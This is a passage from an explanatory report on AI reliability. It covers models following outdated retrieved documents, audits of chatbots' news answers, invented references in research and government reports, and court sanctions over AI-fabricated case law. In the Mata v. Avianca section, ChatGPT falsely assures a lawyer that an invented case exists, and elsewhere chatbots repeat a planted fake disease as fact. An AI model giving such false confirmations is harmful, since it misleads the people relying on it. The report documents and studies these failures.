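The larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%), though the paper does not specify whether its prompt included the instruction. It lost fewer in other fields, including 12 of 46 in law, but those samples are small.

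Models followed current documents just as readily. Six open models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes when given the up-to-date version of each medical document, and no correct answer became wrong. This readiness to follow documents makes retrieval useful, but it also makes outdated documents harmful.

Asking a model whether a document is out of date does not solve the problem. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B called most of the outdated ones "uncertain". When the researchers later used the same recommendations in questions, both models usually followed them anyway. Llama gave 53 answers to questions whose document it had labelled superseded. Of these, 35 were wrong, including 32 that gave exactly the old advice.

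All these tests use one short statement at a time. A real search often returns several long pages, some of which may contradict the old one, so the rates do not measure how often assistants make this mistake in daily use.

### Why a date helps less than an expiry notice

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a document's date could solve this problem, using 50 reversals for which official sources gave a clear end date. They kept the document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. In the *Chevron* example, the old rule would be the right answer in 2023 but the wrong one in 2025. A model that uses dates properly should change its answer in every case.

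With dates alone, the two large models changed their answers in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When a sentence was added saying when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47. Both models changed their answers in all 50 cases when the same information was in a small table. The smaller models improved much less.

The researchers also looked for the effect inside the two large models, using up to 20 reversals for each. Copying the internal numbers for the question's date from a prompt where the guidance still applied into one where it had lapsed pushed the model back towards the old answer. Copying the numbers for the document's date had almost no effect. The models can evidently use information about when guidance applies, at least when choosing between two fixed answers, as they did here.

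The result is less surprising given that a document from 2019 may still be correct in 2025, so its date alone doesn't show whether it is outdated. With an expiry notice, the model only has to compare two dates. Finding out that the guidance has lapsed and adding that information to the old document is harder. Somebody at Northwick would have to mark the 2024 warranty page as valid until March 2026. An AI judge that checks whether documents are current would need the same information.

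### Putting newer documents first

A simpler safeguard is to change which document reaches the model. An ordinary search of this kind picks the text whose meaning is closest to the question. Ahmed and colleagues added a second step, called re-ranking, which scores the best four matches again:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text states that it replaces older guidance

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose Northwick's files date from 2016 to 2026. The 2024 warranty page has a similarity of 0.9 to Dana's question, so it scores 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. The 2026 page is worded slightly differently and has a similarity of 0.8, but it scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, so the assistant would now use it.

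The researchers tried this with one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, re-ranking reduced poisoning in all four comparisons:

| Field and model | Ordinary search | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The reductions range from 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and more than half of the answers are still wrong. In an earlier, idealised experiment, a rule that preferred the newest document cut poisoning to zero for both GPT-4o and Claude, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the system can pick out the right text.

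Without dates, re-ranking made little difference, and in one comparison the rate rose by 1.1 points. With wrong dates, re-ranking never chose the current document. A company's website could easily have wrong dates. If Northwick moved its old pages to a new system and the software stamped them all with the date of the move, the 2024 warranty would look like the newest page.

### Outdated answers from assistants in public use

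The experiments explain how answers become outdated, but they don't measure how often users get outdated answers. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a large international audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 3,113 news questions, including local ones. Journalists at the broadcasters assessed the answers to a shared set of 30 questions, and the audit's main percentages cover those 2,709 answers.

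The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About sourcing, 31% of the answers had serious problems, such as a cited page that did not support the claim or no source at all, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, far more than the others, but all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

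The report lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems. At the end of May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office.

Some of these errors came from old sources. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Other errors appeared even when the assistant cited a current source. In May 2025, Gemini gave an answer from before the election, describing Donald Trump's second term as a possibility, while citing a White House page with the correct information. Ahmed and colleagues found that models nearly always follow a current document, but their documents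 were one-line statements, and a model can more easily miss the relevant information in a long web page.

In its press release, the EBU (2025) describes the accuracy problems behind the 20% figure as including both hallucinated details and outdated information, so the figure does not measure outdated answers alone. The results also depend on which questions are asked. "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" led to significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers, compared with 9% for a question about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. An audit with more questions about fast-moving events would probably report a higher rate.

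The BBC's own results suggest some improvement since its smaller study six months earlier. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, though the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants the first time. The international study does not seem to have been repeated in 2026. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in its coverage of an EBU event in Geneva. Those figures describe assistants that are now about a year and a half old.

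The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since begun to test timeliness directly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 questions by hand. One of their five criteria is whether an answer is current and whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. The opening summary gives no percentage for these errors. Full Fact says they matter most when they concern people's rights or entitlements, and the questions include one on asylum support.

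Asking a chatbot the same questions every day can catch a problem that asking them once would miss. If it gives the old figure on Sunday and the new one on Monday, a tester who asks once will record a failure or a success, depending on the day.

### How much of the error is staleness?

News from the past few hours is an especially good test of search, because no model can have learned it in training. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026 and put each one to six chatbots the same day. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly. When the researchers switched search off for some of the models, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing at random would score 20%, so the models could often work out the likely answer from the options. Without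 options, accuracy with search was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, sorts the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it answered from a related source with different facts. Neither category isolates outdated answers. The second could include answers drawn from an old article, but also answers from a current article that gives another figure. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot instead used an industry website that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%, but nothing suggests that either source's figure was outdated.

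*AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, a July 2026 test by the marketing blog Search Engine World, comes closer to measuring how often answers are outdated. It put 50 questions to 15 assistants in both German and English. The correct answer had recently changed for 44 of the questions and stayed the same for the other six. The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers, all to the 44 questions, which is about 18% of their answers to those questions. The blog reports 16% because it counts all 1,500 answers, including those to the six unchanged questions.

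In 195 answers to six questions about facts that had not changed, the assistants never wrongly said that something had changed. Six questions are too few to show that this never happens, but one of them made the error easy to make. A German commission had recommended raising the broadcasting fee from €18.36 to €18.94, and the proposal received a lot of attention but had not become law. All 15 assistants correctly gave the fee as €18.36.

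Of 100 answers from each assistant, Claude had none that were outdated or wrong, ChatGPT had 8, Gemini 16 and Copilot 52. The author attributes the best results to visibly searching for every question, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Copilot searched too. The language of the question also made a difference. ChatGPT gave the current 7% VAT rate for German restaurant meals when asked in German, but the old 19% rate when asked in English.

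The blog does not report how many of the 242 answers were outdated and how many were wrong in other ways. Mistral's answer that Germany's national public transport ticket cost €49 a month in 2026 was clearly outdated, since that was the 2024 price and the ticket now costs €63. Perplexity gave €12,816 as the basic tax allowance, which matched neither the 2025 nor the 2026 amount. The author scored what appeared on the screen and describes the counts as directional, so small gaps between assistants mean little.

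## How far have invented references entered research papers and official reports?

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections in 2025. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers.

Three of the collections consist of preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. arXiv covers mathematics, physics and computing, bioRxiv covers biology, and SSRN covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds articles from medical and biological journals.

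### Counting inventions without identifying them

The researchers worked in five steps:

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and looked for a similar one in two databases of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found a match for 95.1% of references.
2. A language model went through the rest and removed those that were probably not academic works, such as news articles. This left 2.33% unmatched.
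3. The software extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. The researchers looked these up in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference as real if Scholar had a matching record, or if several papers had cited the same title.
5. They compared the share still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use, and counted only the increase as invented.

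The last step is necessary because misprints, obscure publications and software errors have always left some references without a match. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and rose sharply in 2023. Suppose a journal prints 10,000 references a month, and the number without a match rose from 100 in 2021 to 130 in 2025. If these causes are as common as before, about 30 of the 130 are invented. The calculation doesn't show which 30, and each of the 130 has about a 23% chance of being invented. Health researchers estimate deaths from a heatwave in a similar way, by comparing total deaths with those in a normal summer.

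The estimate depends on ordinary errors staying equally common. If authors have started to cite more blog posts, or preprints too new for the databases, some of those real sources would be counted as inventions. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that language models are the main cause. On arXiv, the rate was higher in subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.441), and the same pattern held when comparing individual papers.

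They consider their total a minimum because they looked only for titles that don't exist. The count leaves out real titles listed with the wrong authors and real papers that don't support the claim they're cited for. They also acknowledge that the method works less well for small specialist venues, for papers full of mathematics, and in fields that leave titles out of references. The fourth step also misses invented titles that several authors have already copied, because those titles look real.

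### The rates in 2025

| Collection | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the total because it is so large. The data end in August, so the total for 2025 is based on the assumption that the trend continued to December.

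The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this was when tools that search the web and assemble citations automatically became common. The rise had not levelled off by the end of their data, but models have improved since then. In November, Queen and Zou (2026) reported in *The shelf life of LLM findings* that recent models rarely invented references when given the prompt on which GPT-3.5 had done badly in Walters and Wilder's 2023 test. The rates for 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to papers written now.

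Fabricated references in published papers were still becoming more common in early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a separate audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. The share of papers citing a work that didn't exist rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Many of the 2026 papers must have been with journals for months, so their authors would have used older models.

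The two audits differ widely on the size of the problem. The *Lancet* figure of one paper in 458 is 0.22%, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even the smallest rise is about nine times the *Lancet* figure. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the audits, gives the *Lancet* total as 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers over the whole period.

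Much of the gap probably comes from the references Topaz's team left out. According to Practical Neurology, they excluded any without a PubMed identifier, the number the database gives each paper. An invented paper has no number of its own, so this rule may have removed many of the invented references. The team also measured how many of their detections were correct, but not how many invented references they missed. The *Lancet* figure is better read as a count of fairly certain cases, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as an estimate of the total, including cases nobody could prove.

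### Who cites invented work, and who gets the credit

Most affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one. Zhao and colleagues found that on arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. They found little sign that a few careless authors with fake reference lists had produced most of the total.

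Papers with invented references tend to have less experienced authors. The researchers compared each paper's last-named author, often the senior member of the team, with last authors of papers from the same field and time. Before 2023, those who cited invented work had published 62% fewer papers than the comparison group on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. On SSRN, about half had no earlier publications. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the comparison group, so the people most likely to cite invented work were also publishing more than before. Rates were higher for people working alone or in small teams than for large teams, perhaps because fewer colleagues read the reference list.

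Experienced academics can publish faulty references too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page includes the case of an editorial co-written by the editors of a higher education journal. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references cited articles that didn't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors.

Many invented papers have invented authors. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on non-existent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. When Zhao and colleagues could match a name to a real researcher in the right field, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Men's names were also 6.4 percentage points more common. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. If models suggested many of these real references,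 they may be shifting credit towards prominent researchers on a much larger scale than the invented references alone would suggest, but the evidence is indirect.

People named in false citations may never learn of them. Nature (2026) reports that the researcher Guillaume Cabanac found a reference to a paper under his name, supposedly published in *Nature*. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 but never formally published, and the DOI didn't lead to it. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that Sarah Richardson learned of a false citation involving her work only because the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed her.

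### What moderators and reviewers miss

arXiv's moderators screen submissions for basic quality but don't audit reference lists. Even so, they reject a disproportionate number of papers with invented references, presumably because those papers have other faults. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found a rate of 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But accepted papers vastly outnumber rejected ones, so an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through.

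Peer review removed few of the remaining invented references. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. This estimate covers only preprints that ended up in a journal, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers rejected papers with fake reference lists. A journal's standing isn't much protection either. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had lower rates of invented references and the least influential tenth had higher rates, but there was no clear trend among the journals in between.

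### The studies that identify individual papers

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for invented references in 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, including their workshops. They confirmed invented references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Those 275 were 2.6% of the 2025 papers, and 154 of them came from EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers mostly checked references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in their own field.

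The AI-detection company GPTZero found over 100 invented references in papers published at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) summarises this result and an investigation of submissions to another AI conference, ICLR 2026. That investigation found at least one hallucination in 60 of 300 submissions sampled from about 20,000. Reviewers had not yet accepted or rejected these submissions, so the ICLR figure isn't comparable with the NeurIPS one. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in the problem.

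Bienz and colleagues checked papers from four conferences on high-performance computing. They found no references with non-existent titles in the 2021 papers, but found 38 in the 2025 papers, in 13 of 353. In one of those 13 papers, more than half the references were wrong. All four conferences required authors to declare any use of AI, but none of the papers' authors declared using it for references. In one paper, the web link for a real reference contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, but the paper's authors had declared using AI only for help with grammar.

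Only one of the 38 titles led to an actual text, an unfinished one on ResearchGate, a site where anybody can upload papers. It had bullet points instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Somebody posted it on the day submissions to the conference closed, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 30 invented references in 14 computing education papers. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

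These counts follow different rules. One of the references in *Testing Our Foundations* has a real title and the right conference, but every author is wrong. Zhao and colleagues would not have counted it, because the title exists. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference if they found no such paper, or if it got at least two main details of a similar paper wrong. The 38 titles from Bienz and colleagues include reworded versions of real ones. So the counts in all three smaller studies may include references that are corrupted rather than fabricated.

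### How a real reference comes to look invented

Sakai and colleagues began with software that flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, then checked the papers by hand. Nine in ten turned out to have no confirmed invention. The number of flags in a paper made a large difference:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
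| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| 5 to 8 | 39 | 32 (82%) |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 (100%) |

A single flag is usually a false alarm. The software may misread a PDF, run two references together or cut off a title, and it can't find works that its databases don't list. Several such mistakes rarely occur in the same paper, so a paper with four or more flags is worth a closer look. But about two-thirds of the papers with invented references had only one or two flags, so ignoring papers with so few would miss most of the affected ones. False alarms were also common in the computing education study, where 30 of 464 suspected cases were confirmed.

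Bibliographic databases also contain errors. Semantic Scholar listed a real paper as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", omitting the final words "language generation tasks". An author who copied that entry would appear to have cited a paper that doesn't exist.

Some invented references probably did not come from a language model. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traced a non-existent work on Google Scholar to papers that cited it in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The work's supposed authors had written about similar subjects, so someone may have garbled a real reference. Zhao and colleagues subtract the earlier rate to account for such cases.

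### From one paper to databases and chatbots

Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can get an entry as soon as somebody cites it. The next author who looks it up can then take the entry as confirmation and cite the paper too. Sakai and colleagues found this had happened with "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly an ACL 2024 paper by Chen, Kumar and Yang. No such paper exists, but Scholar listed it and more than one paper cited it. In another case, an incorrect entry for a real paper spread to hundreds of later citations.

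Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of invented references in all four collections. Many authors would not notice them. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. Developers also train models on many of the same open papers, so a later model could learn an invented reference as if it were real.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team at the University of Gothenburg tested what happens when false research is already online. In 2024 they invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, with symptoms of sore eyes and darkened skin around them. They published a blog post about it in March and two preprints in April and May, and included many clues that the research was fake. The lead author worked at a non-existent university, the paper thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, and the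 funding came from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation".

Chatbots repeated the claims about bixonimania as medical information. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. A paper in the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* also cited one of the preprints. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Several chatbots corrected their answers after *Nature* described the experiment in April.

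The preprints existed, so checking for the source would not have caught these chatbots' error, which was to rely on a document that a careful reader would have rejected. The experiment also doesn't measure how often this happens. The fake texts were the only ones available on an invented term like "bixonimania", whereas a false claim about a well-known disease would appear alongside thousands of accurate ones.

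### Government and consultancy reports

Official reports seldom go through peer review, but they can influence policy directly. In May 2025, the US government's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report on children's health that cited studies that did not exist. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found seven of them. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as the author of one on teenage anxiety, told them she had not written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government replaced the report with a corrected version but maintained that its substance was unchanged. Zhao and colleagues cite the report as an example of hallucinated content in government policy documents.

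The consultancy Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the review in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The review also attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judgment. In October, the department published a revised version that removed the false material and disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model. Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee, and the department said the recommendations stood.

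The problem recurred in 2026 at another large consultancy. Hale (2026) reported in June, in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, that a KPMG publication about AI contained many hallucinations.

In both the American and the Australian case, officials removed the false references but defended the conclusions. That may be reasonable if the evidence never depended on those references, but readers would need to know what else supported each claim. Both cases came to light because outsiders looked up the references. Zhao and colleagues counted false references in scientific papers, but nobody has done the same for government reports. Zhao's team expects such errors to be more common in government reports than in science because there is no comparable index to check against.

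### What happens to the authors

In May 2026, arXiv announced the toughest known penalty for unchecked LLM output, beginning with a one-year ban from posting on arXiv. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote in a post reproduced by FlowingData (2026) that the penalty applies when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". He argued that such evidence makes everything else in the paper untrustworthy. According to 404 Media, the examples included hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to change a summary.

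arXiv still allows authors to use AI, but its code of conduct makes each author fully responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. CERN Courier (2026) calls the policy a "one-strike rule" and quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, on the same requirement for incontrovertible evidence.

*Cureus* retracted the bixonimania paper, and a professor at the University of Hong Kong resigned as associate dean in December 2025 after a scandal over AI-generated references. Bienz and colleagues want conferences to consider rejecting, without review, papers that contain invented references, or treating such references as misconduct as serious as making up data. Sakai and colleagues oppose penalizing papers already accepted. They point out that reviewers accepted these papers for their scientific contribution, and that authors can publish a correction in the ACL's online archive.

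Sakai and colleagues' main objection is that an invented reference doesn't prove that the person citing it used AI. Somebody who copied the "Distraction-based attack prompts" entry from Google Scholar would have cited a non-existent paper without using a chatbot. They accept that this person would still have cited a paper without opening it. Whether the penalty is fair therefore depends on its purpose. A rule against citing unread work would cover this case, but arXiv's rule concerns unchecked output from a language model, which the reference alone can't prove.

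A paper may have dozens of authors, only one of whom compiled the references. Bienz and colleagues warn that the discovery of a fake reference can damage the reputation of co-authors who knew nothing about it. They advise every co-author to check the full list before submission, which would be reasonable for a team of three but would duplicate a lot of work for a team of fifty.

Enforcement could also be uneven. arXiv uses an algorithm that looks for AI-written text to decide which papers need scrutiny. When a critic raised the possibility of bias, Dietterich agreed that both the algorithm and the moderators might be biased, and invited researchers to study them. If the algorithm flags some groups' writing more often, their invented references are more likely to be found than those of other groups. Newcomers would probably be banned more often in any case, because they cite invented work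 more often, and a year without arXiv may harm them more than it would an established professor.

Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Moderators would have to find an estimated 3,353 invented references a month among hundreds of thousands of real ones, and confirm each by hand before banning anyone.

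## What happens when invented cases reach a court?

Many courts decide legal questions by following earlier decisions, so lawyers cite a case for almost every point. The other side can look up each case and has good reason to look for weaknesses in the filing, whereas a false reference in a research paper can go unnoticed for years. The court can also punish whoever filed a false citation. *Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous, and Charlotin's database now lists well over a thousand decisions about AI errors in court.

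### What the lawyers did in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel, sets a two-year deadline for suing. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the time Avianca spent in bankruptcy did not count toward the two years.

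Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised for about 30 years but only in state courts. Judge P. Kevin Castel recounted in *Mata v. Avianca* that Schwartz had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". His first prompt told the chatbot to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. The reply supported that argument but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked it to "provide case law in support", to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and to "show me more cases". He worded all these prompts as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT supplied names, citations and excerpts.

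Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. LoDuca read it for style and did not look up any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. Castel couldn't find several of them either, so in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, but it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca then filed copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions, six of which ChatGPT had written. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim by a different man who couldn't board an overbooked flight. Another, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

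Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He testified that he thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". The lawyers admitted the truth only in late May, after Castel threatened them with sanctions.

In June 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He had no objection to lawyers using AI, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had told the truth in March or April. He kept the penalty small partly because they were sincerely sorry, had no disciplinary record and had already suffered a lot of bad publicity. On the same day, he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

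### Which duty a lawyer breaks, and whether intent matters

The main rule for civil cases in American federal courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports their legal points or that they have a serious argument for changing it. Castel reasoned that a fake decision can't support a legal point because it isn't existing law. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court added that lawyers must at least read the cases they rely on. Failing to check therefore breaks the rule, whichever tool produced the error. Some courts now also make lawyers certify their citations or disclose their use of AI, but courts still base most penalties on the older duties.

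Whether a court must find bad faith before penalising a lawyer depends partly on who raises the matter. If the opponent seeks a penalty under Rule 11, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and after that the court can penalise merely unreasonable conduct. If the judge raises the matter, as Castel did, the lawyer has no grace period, and federal courts in New York require bad faith.

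Bad faith includes knowing that something is probably false and avoiding finding out, even without a plan to deceive. Castel would have treated Schwartz's poor research alone as merely unreasonable, but Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. LoDuca had made no inquiry before declaring under penalty of perjury that the filing was true.

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed serious consequences without finding bad faith. Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, was paid with public funds to appeal a client's sentence for drug offences. The judges became suspicious because the file containing his brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI product from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw.

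The judges found three false quotations, all attributed to real authorities. Howe's main brief also said that the court had reversed an increase in a defendant's sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. When the judges demanded an explanation, Howe admitted that a staff member had used CoCounsel to write the first draft. He had then worked on it for six hours without properly checking the citations.

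The cases Howe cited were real, and the judges thanked him for his candour. They still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent their opinion to the officials responsible for discipline. They relied on a lawyer's duties of competence and candour, which they said include verifying every citation.

### What separates a fine from a lost case

Penalties vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had used AI to draft most or all of a brief, had not checked it, and was not forthcoming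 when the court asked about it.

Two Tennessee lawyers paid far more in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a Sixth Circuit decision from March. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* counts over 24 fake citations in their briefs, and Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the sanctions at more than $100,000. As LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) explains, the lawyers repeatedly cited a real case for a quotation about when a claim counts as frivolous. The case doesn't contain the quotation and is about how to calculate lawyers' fees. The court did not expressly find that the lawyers had used AI, and didn't need to, because the rule it applied covers any misconduct in arguing an appeal.

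In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla (2026) went further and ended the case by ruling against the lawyer's client. Flycatcher had sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement and dealing in stolen goods. Steven Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue. In June 2025, he filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist.

Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, had sent Feldman a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check his next draft instead. Failla then ordered Feldman to explain himself. He replied with a letter about the scribes of ancient Assyria, which attributed a quotation to *Mata* that does not appear there. While waiting for the hearing, he submitted another brief with another invented case. He told Failla that he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI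 review, but admitted that he had never fully checked its citations himself.

Before ending a case as a punishment, courts in New York's federal circuit weigh five factors:

- whether the lawyer acted in bad faith;
- how far the misconduct harmed the other side;
- whether it was part of a pattern;
- whether and when the lawyer corrected it;
- whether it is likely to happen again.

Failla found that all five counted against Feldman. She struck out Affable's papers and entered a default judgment for Flycatcher, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. She left the amount of damages for later. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, she has since ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, noting that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect it from him directly.

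The clearest difference between *Flycatcher* and the cases that ended in a fine is that Feldman persisted after several warnings. The number of false citations explains less of the difference in penalties. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* describes a lawyer who was fined and referred for discipline after filings with at least 46 hallucinations, whereas Howe cited no invented cases and lost both his client and his fee.

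Candour helps, but it doesn't guarantee a light penalty. Howe owned up at the first opportunity and arguably fared worse than the lawyers in *Mata*, who had misled the court for weeks. One likely reason is that when Judge Castel decided *Mata* in 2023, he could call the submission of fake cases unprecedented, which is no longer true.

### When prosecutors, judges and arbitrators rely on invented cases

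American judges sometimes sign orders that one side's lawyer has drafted, and invented cases can enter a ruling this way. *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), a Georgia Supreme Court case, involved a woman serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes who had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the state's arguments against a new trial and an order denying one. The order contained false citations, and the trial judge signed it. Payne's lawyer hadn't noticed them either, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

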